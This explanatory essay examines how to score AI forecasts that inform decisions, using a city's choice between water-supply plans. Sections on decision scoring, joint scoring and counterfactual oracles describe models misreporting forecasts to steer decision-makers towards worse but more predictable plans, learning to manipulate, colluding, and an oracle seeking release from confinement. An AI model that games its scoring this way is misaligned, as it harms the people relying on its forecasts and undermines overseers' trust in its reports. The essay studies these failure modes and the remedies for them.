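Suppose the last forecast for plan A was 0.5 and an engineer raises it to 0.65. If the market ends at 0.7, the engineer earns about 0.08. If it ends at 0.5, the engineer loses about 0.05.

The martingale rule explains why an honest report can be profitable here. If the engineer reports honestly and later forecasters believe the report, the engineer's best guess of the final forecast is 0.65. But the engineer also has a reason to exaggerate, because the payment is higher when the final forecast is close to certainty, and an exaggerated report might push it there. Later forecasters bring their own information, which gradually removes the effect of the exaggeration. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too few people follow them to correct an exaggeration.

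Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, given enough later forecasters, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by misreporting while the others are honest. They assume that all forecasters start from the same beliefs and reason perfectly, and that their information is independent once the true outcome is fixed. Fifty copies of one model would badly violate the last assumption. There are also other equilibria. In one, all forecasters repeat the same number, but they earn nothing. In another, they all swap the meanings of "yes" and "no", which the researchers consider implausible.

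They did not run the market with real forecasters, and they call for such tests. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took too long, so the organisers settled the market at its final prices. The market correctly predicted 75 per cent of the replications, but the survey does not count this as evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had believed that real results would settle their bets. It compares a market that everyone knows will settle itself to a bubble, with no fundamental value to constrain the price.

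### After a fail or a pass

If the model fails the check on plan A, the council knows that one of the four numbers is wrong, but not which one, or whether plan A is a bad plan. The council should ask what evidence each number is based on. Perhaps the 0.75 is based on a recent report that the national government will guarantee the loan, and the 0.7 for funding is out of date. Raising the 0.7 to 0.9 makes all four numbers agree.

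The council needs to resolve this contradiction before choosing only if it could change which plan is ahead. If plan B's forecast is 0.55, plan A is ahead at either 0.65 or 0.75. If plan B's forecast is 0.70, plan A is ahead at 0.75 but behind at 0.65, so the council shouldn't rely on the forecasts until it has resolved the contradiction.

The council should first ask each question in a separate conversation, as Paleka and colleagues did, and then show the model any contradictions between its answers. A model that sees all four questions at once can make its answers agree without knowing any more about water systems. *Dutch Books for Language Models* also finds that coherence varies strongly with how researchers ask for the forecasts.

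Passing a check justifies only a modest increase in trust. Suppose half of similar forecasts are good enough to use, and good ones pass a check 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 50 per cent. A pass then raises the probability that a forecast is good from 0.5 to about 0.62, and a fail lowers it to about 0.29. Further checks add less if the same forecasts tend to pass them all.

A human simulator, which reports what people would believe, could pass every check in this section. Suppose that jammed meters would hide some interruptions under plan A, as in the earlier example for plan B. The engineers don't foresee this, and believe that supply will hold with probability 0.9 if the funding lasts and 0.4 if it doesn't. With a 0.7 chance that the funding lasts, the overall probability is 0.75, so their numbers are consistent. The simulator repeats these numbers, meets its milestones according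 to the meters, and does well under reciprocal scoring, which rewards predicting what other people think. To catch the error early, the council would need a milestone that doesn't depend on the meters, such as the number of residents who report a dry tap.

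## How can forecasts be scored when only one plan is carried out?

Even after ten years, the council will see the outcome of only the plan it adopted. If the council chooses its plan based on the model's forecasts, the model can improve its score by steering the council towards a plan whose outcome is easy to predict.

Suppose the old pipes are in worse condition than in the earlier examples. The model believes that plan A would succeed with probability 0.65 and plan B with probability 0.10, and the council will adopt the plan with the higher forecast. If the model reports both numbers honestly, the council adopts plan A and the model's expected Brier loss is

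0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275

If the model reports 0.05 for plan A and an honest 0.10 for plan B, the council adopts plan B. The expected loss is then

0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

The false report more than halves the model's expected loss and lowers the city's chance of uninterrupted supply from 65 to 10 per cent.

The model's record would not reveal the problem. The false forecast is about plan A, which the council never carries out, so it is never scored. If the model did this in many cities, about 10 per cent of the adopted plans would succeed, as it had forecast, and the model would look well calibrated.

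In this example the model gains from misreporting whenever plan B's probability is below 0.35, because plan B is then more predictable than plan A. If that probability were 0.40, plan B would have an expected loss of 0.24, and the model would do better by reporting honestly.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. Some patients have a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. A model could forecast a 90 per cent chance of death without the care and a falsely higher chance with it, leading the hospital to withhold the care. The model's expected Brier loss would then be 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it forecast honestly and the hospital provided the care.

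Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010. As Hudson explains, they proved that no symmetric scoring rule can solve it for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule, such as the Brier rule, treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which ones the decision-maker prefers.

The same problem affects the decision markets that Hanson proposed, which cancel bets on any option not taken. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to the market. The market probability of profit is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the figure for solar should be 1/3. Traders earn money for improving on the previous forecast.

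If the trader corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the trader has not improved the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9. This example involves no late news, which Hanson blamed for the bias in Dynomight's coin markets.

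*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several remedies, including scoring forecasts on a substitute outcome or on something observed before the decision. The council could score the model's forecast of next month's pipe survey, for instance, since the survey will happen whichever plan the council adopts. But that would not test the model's forecast of what would happen over ten years under plan A.

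### Adopting the worse plan one time in twenty

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose at random, with some chance of adopting every plan, and to divide the score by the probability of the plan adopted:

score = ordinary score for the adopted plan / probability of adopting that plan

If the council adopts a plan 5 per cent of the time, the score for that plan's forecast is multiplied by twenty. The table shows the model's expected loss if the council adopts the plan with the higher forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other plan 5 per cent.

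| Method | Honest forecasts | Plan A reported as 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt the higher forecast | 0.2275 | 0.0900 |
| Random choice, ordinary score | 0.2206 | 0.1149 |
| Random choice, weighted score | 0.3175 | 0.6775 |

Random choice alone doesn't help much, because the model can still make the predictable plan much more likely. With the weights, the expected loss is the sum of the losses for both plans, whichever one the council favours, so misreporting plan A adds (0.65 − 0.05)² = 0.36 to the expected loss.

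Chen and colleagues compare the council to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question from each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and more weight to those less likely to be chosen.

They also prove that, in a market, honest reports can be every forecaster's best choice only if every plan has some chance of adoption. If two forecasters disagree only about a plan that the council will never adopt, any given report would earn them the same expected score. The same report would therefore be best for both, but it can't match both forecasters' beliefs.

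Dynomight's 20-sided die does the same without weights, because it gives each plan a 1 in 40 chance of being tested regardless of what the forecasts are. In both schemes, the random choice also helps with confounding.

The drawback is that the council must sometimes adopt a plan it expects to fail. Adopting plan B 5 per cent of the time lowers the chance of success by 0.05 × (0.65 − 0.10) = 0.0275. If an interruption costs 400 million, as in the earlier example, the policy costs the city 11 million on average.

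Lowering the chance of adopting plan B to 0.1 per cent would reduce the cost to about 0.2 million, but plan B's score would then be multiplied by a thousand. The scores would vary so much that the council would need about 50 times as many decisions to measure the model's average loss as precisely. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses this kind of weighting to train software agents in simulation, where decisions are easy to repeat. A city makes few decisions like this one, and each takes ten years to score.

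The council might also be unwilling to carry out a plan chosen at random. Few councils would adopt plan B because of a dice roll after hearing that it has a 10 per cent chance of success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may not believe a council that commits to doing so. The council doesn't have to fix the probabilities in advance, but forecasters must believe that every plan has some chance of being chosen and that the council will weight the scores correctly.

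### Paying for results

The council could instead reward the model for how well the recommended plan turns out. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies rewards under which an expert does best by recommending the best plan for the decision-maker. The simplest is a fixed share of the value achieved. If uninterrupted supply is worth 1 and failure 0, a full share averages 0.65 under plan A and 0.10 under plan B, so the model does best by recommending plan A.

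To learn the 0.65 as well, the council can sell the model shares at a steadily rising price. The model should keep buying until the next share would cost more than it is worth, so the price at which it stops reveals its forecast. In a simple version, a model that stops at price p earns

py − p²/2

where y is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under plan A the model does best by stopping at 0.65, which earns it about 0.21 on average. Under plan B the most it could expect is 0.005.

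This reward is half the difference between y and the Brier loss, which makes it the Brier rule with a bonus for success. The bonus makes the rule asymmetric, so Othman and Sandholm's proof doesn't apply. With any smaller bonus, a plan that is certain to fail would sometimes have a higher expected reward than one with a slight chance of success.

The method reveals much less when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose the council values normal supply at 1, brief interruptions at 0.5 and contaminated water at 0. The model might assign these outcomes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, or of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. Both forecasts have an expected value of 0.65, but the risk of contamination is four times as high in the first. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a reward which always favours the best recommendation cannot also give the expert a positive incentive to reveal which forecast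 is right. Such a reward can elicit only the recommendation and its expected value.

Rewarding an expert for correctly predicting the details of an outcome would favour plans with predictable results. In one example, the best action leads to any of several outcomes with equal probability, while another action is certain to lead to a bad one. Under the Brier rule, the expert would recommend the action with the bad outcome.

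Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a case with two experts. The first knows which action is best and earns a share of the value. The second forecasts the results of that action, and its forecast is scored with the Brier score. This works because the second expert cannot overrule the first. A council could learn the risk of contamination this way, but only if it had already given up the option of rejecting the plan because of that risk.

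The council must also be able to measure how well things turned out. Hudson notes that it is often hard to specify what a decision-maker values, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's values or ability to report them. If the council relied on the city's meters, a plan that jammed them could earn the model a full reward.

If there are several experts, the council cannot let any of them profit from failure, so an engineer who doubts plan A could not bet against it. The council also generally cannot pay experts according to how much they change its mind. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying them according to the expected value of their information, judged before they reveal it.

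An expert, such as an engineer whose firm would build plan A, may also have a personal interest in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments for such experts. According to Chen and colleagues, these payments compensate experts for decisions they dislike, but apply only to forecasts of things the decision cannot affect. The payments could help the council get an honest forecast of a drought, but not of whether plan A will work.

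### Two models in competition

Hudson's solution allows the council to adopt the best plan every time without specifying in advance how much each outcome is worth. The council asks two models for forecasts and scores each on how much it beats the other:

score of model 1 = loss of model 2 − loss of model 1

With more than two models, the council compares each one with the average of the others. The scores always add up to zero. If there are only two models and they make the same forecasts, adopting a more predictable plan lowers both losses equally, so neither model improves its score by steering the council towards that plan.

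For each plan, the council believes the more favourable of the two models' forecasts, and it adopts the plan that then looks best. In the water example, if both models forecast honestly, the council adopts plan A and the models tie. If only model 1 reports 0.05 for plan A, the council still adopts it because model 2 reports 0.65, and model 1 finishes 0.36 behind model 2. If both report 0.05, the council adopts plan B and the models tie, but either model could have gained 0.36 by reporting 0.65 instead.

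Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium under these rules, and that in every equilibrium the council adopts the plan it would choose if it knew the true probabilities. The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows those probabilities and tries to maximise its own score, and that the council can consistently rank the possible forecasts. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scores of this kind have this property, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

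If there are only two models, and the council ranks uncertain outcomes roughly as expected-utility theory requires, it can average their forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one. With three or more models, a single honest model may be unable to outweigh the others.

The guarantee is weaker for the plan the council rejects. Both models could report any probability below 0.65 for plan B without penalty, because the council would still adopt plan A. They have less room to misreport if the two plans' true probabilities are closer. Suppose plan B's true probability is 0.55 and model 2 reports only 0.20. Model 1 could then report 0.66, get plan B adopted and outscore model 2 by about 0.11.

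Hudson considers having the council always adopt a plan on which the models disagree, so that honesty about every plan is strictly better than dishonesty. But if the models reported 0.10 and 0.11 for plan B and agreed on plan A, the council would have to adopt plan B even if it preferred plan A. It is safer to choose at random among only the plans the council would be willing to adopt. With competing models, this is enough to encourage honest forecasts for those plans, and the council never has to risk a disastrous plan.

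Real plans also come in many versions. If "plan A" leaves the choice of contractor open, the forecast might influence that choice, so the council should list each version separately. Hudson shows how to search a long list by splitting it in half, asking for forecasts for each half, keeping the better one and repeating. This takes ten comparisons for 1,024 versions. A shortcut is to ask a separate model which version the council will choose, then compare that version with all the others as a group. None of these methods deals with forecasts that affect events through their readers' reactions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, studies those forecasts.

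Hudson tested joint scoring in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions whose predicted outcomes it preferred. The training method accounted for how each forecast changed the decision, so the models could learn to manipulate that decision.

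Models trained with ordinary scoring did learn this. They became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With joint scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving, whether a model competed against an exact copy of itself or a slightly different version, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the network.

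In a second experiment, Hudson retrained models that had learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different versions removed the behaviour faster and more completely than training in which forecasts could not affect the decision. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score or more than two forecasters.

This is good evidence that the incentive works as intended in a simple setting, where training can include many decisions and their outcomes. It is less clear how to apply the method to a large language model, which gets most of its knowledge from text before any such training. A discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* includes doubts about whether training on data that the model's predictions cannot affect would produce the right incentives.

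### Private knowledge and collusion

Hudson leaves open what happens when forecasters have different information. A version of the water example shows how the method could then fail. Suppose plan B succeeds with probability 0.90 if the main under the river is sound and 0.10 if it is corroded. Model 1 knows that it is corroded. Model 2 thinks there is a 0.75 chance that it is sound, so its forecast for plan B is

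0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70

Both models give plan A a probability of 0.65. If they report honestly, the council believes model 2's more favourable forecast for plan B and adopts that plan. Model 1 finishes 0.36 ahead, whereas the two would have tied under plan A. Model 1 therefore gains from the council's mistake and has no incentive to tell model 2 about the corrosion.

If both models were honest, averaging their forecasts would give plan B 0.40 and lead the council to adopt plan A. But model 1 could report 0.10 for plan A, which would lower that plan's average to 0.375. The council would then adopt plan B, and model 1 would again finish 0.36 ahead. Averaging therefore brings back the original problem, in which a model misreports its forecast for the better plan to get the worse one adopted.

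Using two copies of one model reduces the differences in information between them. Hudson considers the problem less worrying in that case and points out that the slightly different versions in the experiments didn't become dishonest. But the differences between those versions came from switching off random parts of one network, so the experiments didn't test a model that has important information its rival lacks.

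Copies might also find it easier to collude. If both report 0.05 for plan A, they tie at zero, as they would if both were honest, so if both favour plan B for some other reason, the scores give them no joint incentive to stop. The method relies on each copy being willing to break the agreement to raise its own score by 0.36.

Hudson notes that coalitions can sometimes help. If the council averages the forecasts of three or more models and one model's dishonest forecast keeps it from choosing the best plan, the others can gain by working together to expose the error. This doesn't help if all the models collude. In the experiment with exact copies, each training step treated the copy's forecast as fixed, which rewards a model for abandoning collusion. The experiment therefore doesn't show what two models would do if each could predict the other's choice.

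## When does a forecast make itself true or false?

Suppose the council has already adopted plan A. The model's forecast can no longer steer the council towards another plan, but it can still change the result. Plan A depends on lenders continuing to renew the city's loans, and they read the forecast too. If the model gives plan A a low chance of success, the lenders may withdraw, which would stop work on the network and cause the plan to fail.

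Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the probability of the event it is about. A gloomy forecast can be self-fulfilling if it leads lenders to withdraw and their withdrawal causes the predicted outcome. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example of a self-defeating forecast, a prediction of the fastest driving route that becomes wrong when many drivers follow it and cause a traffic jam.

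Let p be the probability of success that the model announces, and f(p) the true probability of success once it has announced p. Suppose plan A succeeds with probability 0.8 if the lenders stay and 0.2 if they withdraw, and that the chance of their staying equals the announced probability. Then

f(p) = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

If the model announces 0.9, the true probability becomes 0.74. If it announces 0.1, the true probability becomes 0.26. Both forecasts are wrong. Only 0.5 is still correct after the lenders react, because f(0.5) = 0.5. A forecast p for which f(p) = p is called a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues treat f(p) as what a well-informed forecaster believes after announcing p, so for them only a fixed point is an honest forecast.

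### One correct forecast, several or none

At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the true probability jump. The graph of f starts at or above 0 when p = 0 and ends at or below 1 when p = 1, so it must meet the line y = p somewhere. If the true probability also moves by at most some constant fraction of any change in the announcement, say 90 per cent, there is exactly one fixed point. In the lenders' example, this fraction is the slope of f, which is 0.6.

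Stronger reactions can produce several. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while depositors use the forecast to decide whether to take their money out. If p is the announced probability of a run, their example is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Each of the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would be correct if the newspaper announced it, but 0.6 is unstable. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the probability that the last one had produced, a forecast that started at 0.55 would move down to 0.1, and one that started at 0.65 would move up to 0.9.

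There may be no fixed point if readers react abruptly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which every possible forecast is wrong. If the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, policymakers impose social distancing and infections stay low. Otherwise they do nothing and infections rise.

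The city would have the same problem if the national government guaranteed its loans whenever the forecast fell below 0.5. Suppose plan A succeeds with probability 0.9 if the government guarantees the loans and 0.4 if it doesn't. Announcing a forecast below 0.5 then makes the true probability 0.9, and announcing 0.5 or higher makes it 0.4, so no forecast is correct. A correct forecast does exist if the government's response changes gradually with the forecast. For example, if the chance of a guarantee falls steadily from 1 at a forecast of 0.4 to 0 at a forecast of 0.6, the correct forecast is about 0.54.

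### The honest forecast can score worst

In the lenders' example, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the model's expected Brier loss is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²

The table splits this loss into a part for inaccuracy, (p − f(p))², and a part for how unpredictable the outcome is, f(p)(1 − f(p)).

| Announced | True probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
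| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only honest forecast, 0.5, has the highest loss. Announcing 1 instead adds 0.04 to the loss for inaccuracy but subtracts 0.09 because the outcome becomes easier to predict. Announcing 0 gives the same loss as announcing 1, although the city's chance of uninterrupted supply is then 20 per cent rather than 80 per cent.

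The logarithmic score deters the model from announcing 0 or 1, but the best-scoring forecasts are still wrong. When the model announces about 0.84, the true probability is 0.70, and when it announces about 0.16, the true probability is 0.30.

Weaker influence leads to smaller errors. If the slope were 0.2 and the correct forecast 0.7, the model would minimise its Brier loss by announcing about 0.77, and the true probability would then be 0.71. When f is a straight line with a slope above 0.5, the forecast that minimises Brier loss is 0 or 1.

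Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this. For each rule they can construct a reaction with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better. They also show that if nature picked a smooth reaction at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast would almost never be a fixed point. The Brier rule shows why. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it must satisfy

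p − f(p) = (slope of f at p) × (p − 0.5)

The left side is the error, which is zero only if readers do not react to small changes around p or if p is exactly 0.5. When the slope is positive, the model's best forecast is further from 0.5 than the true probability is.

### How large the error can be

The same equation limits how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier rule, its error can't exceed half the steepest slope of f. For the lenders, that limit is 0.3, and the actual error is 0.2. Under the logarithmic rule, the limit is about 0.22 times the steepest slope, or 0.13 for the lenders.

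A forecast can have a small error and still be far from the fixed point. Suppose the lenders' confidence follows the forecast almost exactly, so that f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for announcements up to 0.8, and f(p) = 0.8 for higher ones. The only correct forecast is 0.8, with an expected Brier loss of 0.16. If the model announces 0, the true probability and the expected loss both fall to 0.024. The model would have an excellent record, although its forecast had ruined a plan that would probably have worked if it had announced 0.8.

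For yes-or-no questions, a suitable scoring rule can keep the error as small as its designer wants if the designer knows an upper limit on the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules for this. To keep the error below 0.01 when the slope is at most 0.6, an exponential rule must punish a given misstatement about 22,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. They prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has similarly extreme differences in punishment. A model trained with such a rule might forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2.

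With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. For example, the council might want separate probabilities for normal supply, brief interruptions and contaminated water. The extra outcome lets the model shift its forecast in a direction that loses little accuracy, while the readers' reaction moves the true probabilities in a direction that improves its score. Under any scoring rule, when the readers' influence is small, some reactions make the highest-scoring forecast wrong by an amount at least proportional to that influence.

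Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier rule. They used 1,000 random reactions, of which 948 gave a result. The average distance between the announced and true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to one probability being 0.07 too high and another 0.07 too low. A quarter of the distances were above 0.138. Errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were therefore common, but the simulated forecaster knew exactly how readers would react and chose its forecasts only to maximise its score. The reactions were random functions, not estimates of how real readers behave.

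### How strongly do readers react?

Measuring f is hard in practice because news that makes a forecaster more pessimistic usually worries its readers too. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), on prediction markets in politics, points out that donors, journalists and campaigners respond to polls, debates and market prices at once. To isolate the effect of prices, researchers would need something like an event that moved prices for an unrelated reason.

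An event of this kind happened in the United States in 2010, when the rating agency Moody's, which judges how likely borrowers are to repay, recalibrated its scale and raised some local governments' ratings although their finances had not changed. Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, found that the upgrades let local governments borrow more and therefore spend more. Each extra dollar of spending raised local income by an estimated $1.90. In a 2015 version of the paper, Adelino and colleagues report that upgraded municipalities also issued more bonds and paid less to borrow than the others.

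This is close to the city's situation, and it suggests lenders respond to a better forecast even when nothing else has changed. But a rating is not a stated probability, and the higher ratings would have been self-fulfilling only if the upgraded municipalities had also become less likely to default.

An election forecast can make itself less likely to come true if it leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home, or more likely if it leads the other side to give up. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which forecasts of each candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result and reduced turnout. The effect on who wins may be small. In the discussion under the blog post *about those claims that the election forecasts hurt the democrats in november* (2021), one contributor argues that polls can sway voters in a primary with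 many similar candidates, but much less in a general election between two parties.

Some forecasters hope their forecasts will prompt people to prevent the predicted outcome. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated students' chances of graduating on time so that schools could help those at risk. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not tell schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. If a student with a low score graduated, the forecast might have been wrong or the school might have helped. Likewise, the council will be unable to interpret its results unless it records how lenders and ministers respond to the forecast.

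*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,305 people, on how people respond to forecasts they attribute to AI. In the main task, participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Participants did not know the prediction, but they knew that the contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes always earned $1 more than taking only the second.

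In the first experiment, 41 per cent took only the second box, compared with 26 per cent of those who were told that a random wheel had determined its contents. In the second, the corresponding figures were 42 to 45 per cent and 15 per cent. Predictions by human experts also had this effect. When the researchers described everyday choices with a similar structure, people gave up the sure gain in 27 per cent of cases if an AI had made the prediction, 37 per cent if a human expert had, and 11 per cent if there was no prediction.

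In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. The prediction was always "both boxes" for half of them and "only the second" for the rest. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, which Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the rise came from the "both boxes" group, whose second box was empty every time. They had an obvious reason to start taking the first box as well, whatever they thought of the AI.

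No AI had predicted anything in these experiments, and only a few dollars were at stake. The results show that people may reason differently when they think an AI has predicted their behaviour, but not how strongly lenders would react to an AI's forecast about a water system.

### Asking what happens if the lenders stay

The council could avoid some of the problem by asking for two forecasts, one if the lenders stay and one if they withdraw. The correct answers are 0.8 and 0.2 regardless of the announced forecast, because the announcement affects plan A only by changing what the lenders do.

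Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this. A conditional forecast does not depend on the announcement if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, and the condition and the outcome share no hidden cause. The Covid forecaster, for example, can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures separately for several scenarios of future air pollution. Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse. Unless both requirements hold, knowing only which variables affect which is not enough to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

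For plan A, the conditions would have to cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome. Residents might use less water after reading it, or the contractor's best engineers might leave. Confounding would also return if the lenders withdrew partly because they had heard about corroded pipes. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may be hard to justify in practice. The council also can't learn from the two numbers how likely the lenders are to stay, because that still depends on what it publishes.

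Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, ordinary scoring may not elicit them, because the announced forecast still influences which condition occurs. The model might lie about a condition that never arises, as it could with a rejected plan. Boeken and colleagues show that the model may also gain by lying about the condition that does arise. Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.90 if the lenders stay and 0.40 if they withdraw, but they stay only if the model reports at least 0.95 for the first probability. If the model honestly reports 0.90, the lenders withdraw and its expected Brier loss is 0.24. If it reports 0.95, they stay and its expected loss is about 0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that every useful ordinary scoring rule fails to prevent such lies for at least some of the ways a forecast might influence the condition.

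They propose two remedies. The first combines payment for results with a smaller bonus for accuracy, and it suits a reader whose goals are known. Suppose the council itself will decide whether to guarantee the loans, and a guarantee would raise the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8. The model earns 1 if plan A succeeds, plus a bonus of at most 0.5 for accuracy. If the model talked the council out of the guarantee, it would lose an average of 0.6 in payment for results and gain at most 0.5 in bonus. Once the council has chosen correctly, the bonus encourages an accurate forecast for that choice. The council must know beforehand that its options differ in value by more than the maximum bonus.

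This remedy does not apply to the lenders, who have goals of their own. In the original example, a model rewarded for plan A's success would announce a success probability of 1, because that would reassure the lenders and raise the true probability to 0.8.

The second remedy penalises only inaccuracy, so the model gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable. In the lenders' example, the honest forecast of 0.5 would have an expected penalty of 0, and a forecast of 1 would have 0.04. Nobody can observe f(p) directly, so the overseer must estimate the penalty from repeated outcomes. If n cities receive the same forecast p and a share s of them succeed, the estimate is

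(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average this equals the squared error, even with only two cities, although individual estimates would then be very noisy. The council has only one city, so it would have to pool its results with those of other cities that have very similar plans and lenders.

### Choosing which forecast comes true

The second remedy gives every fixed point the same expected penalty of zero, so it cannot determine which one the model should announce. In the bank example, 0.1 and 0.9 are equally correct forecasts of a run, but the bank will probably survive if the model announces 0.1 and collapse if it announces 0.9, so whoever chooses the forecast largely decides the outcome.

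Ordinary scoring can determine this choice by accident. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a strictly proper rule never makes a forecaster prefer a fixed point that lies between two others. The Brier loss is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 0.24 at 0.6. The model could reduce its expected loss further, to about 0.05, by announcing that a run is certain, which would make a run about 95 per cent likely. Some training methods remove this incentive, but the fixed point that the model reaches may then depend on where it started.

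The council can make the choice itself by privately asking the model for f, the probability of success if the council published 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on. If several forecasts would each be correct once published, the council can publish the one with the best result without misleading anyone. But the outcome will test only the published figure, so the council has to trust the model's predictions of how lenders would react to the others.

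In the lenders' example the council has no such choice, because 0.5 is the only correct forecast. The council could raise the chance of success to 0.8 by announcing 1, but lenders who noticed that such forecasts were often wrong would stop believing them, and f would change. It would be safer to get the lenders to commit their money for the full ten years before publishing anything. The probability of success would then be 0.8 whatever the model announced, so 0.8 would be the forecast with the best expected score.

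## Can a forecaster be trained to gain nothing by influencing events?

A model can gain from a self-fulfilling forecast only if its score depends on events that the forecast has influenced, so developers could score the model only when nobody has read its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for oracles, AI systems that affect the world only by answering questions. The paper assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, some answer would lead people to release it from confinement, and being released would give it the highest possible reward.

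Their counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system that earns a reward only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. For the council's question about plan A, it would work like this:

1. The model gives a probability that supply will be uninterrupted in ten years.
2. A random device hides the answer with a small probability, say 5 per cent.
3. If the answer stays visible, the operators switch the model off with a reward of zero, and only then does the council read it.
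4. If the device hides the answer, nobody reads it. An automatic system waits ten years, checks the outcome and rewards the model using a proper scoring rule.

Visible answers always earn zero, so the model can gain only in hidden rounds. In those rounds its answer cannot affect the outcome, so the scoring rule works as it does for weather forecasts. The best answer is therefore the probability of success in a world where nobody has read the answer.

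In the lenders' example, suppose the lenders stay with probability 0.7 when they see no forecast. Plan A then succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. In hidden rounds, a forecast of 0.62 has an expected Brier loss of about 0.24, while a forecast of 1, which was one of the two best under ordinary scoring, has an expected loss of 0.38.

Hiding the answer also removes the incentive to steer the council towards a predictable plan, because a hidden answer cannot affect the council's choice. Hudson's joint scoring removes this incentive without hiding the answer, but it does not deal with the lenders' reactions.

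*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version that needs no reward. A predictor receives a sequence of past observations in which a special message marks each occasion when nobody saw its prediction. It always predicts what would come next if that message appeared again.

### An answer about a world without the answer

If the council and the lenders do read the forecast, the probability of success becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.572. The model's answer of 0.62 is correct only if they don't read it.

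Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company i earns 26 − i. If people read it, the company earns 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network learned only from rounds in which nobody read its predictions. Its error in those rounds fell to zero, but its published predictions remained wrong. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, it predicts 6, and the company then earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only prediction that would come true after publication is 10.5.

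The answer can mislead the council more seriously if reading it changes how the council would run the plan. Suppose the model gives plan A a probability of 0.65 and plan B 0.55. The low figure for plan B might prompt the council to hire more repair crews, which would raise plan B's true probability to 0.75. If the council only compared the two answers, it would reject plan B, even though the extra crews would have made it the better plan. The council should therefore write its likely response into the plan and ask about that version too.

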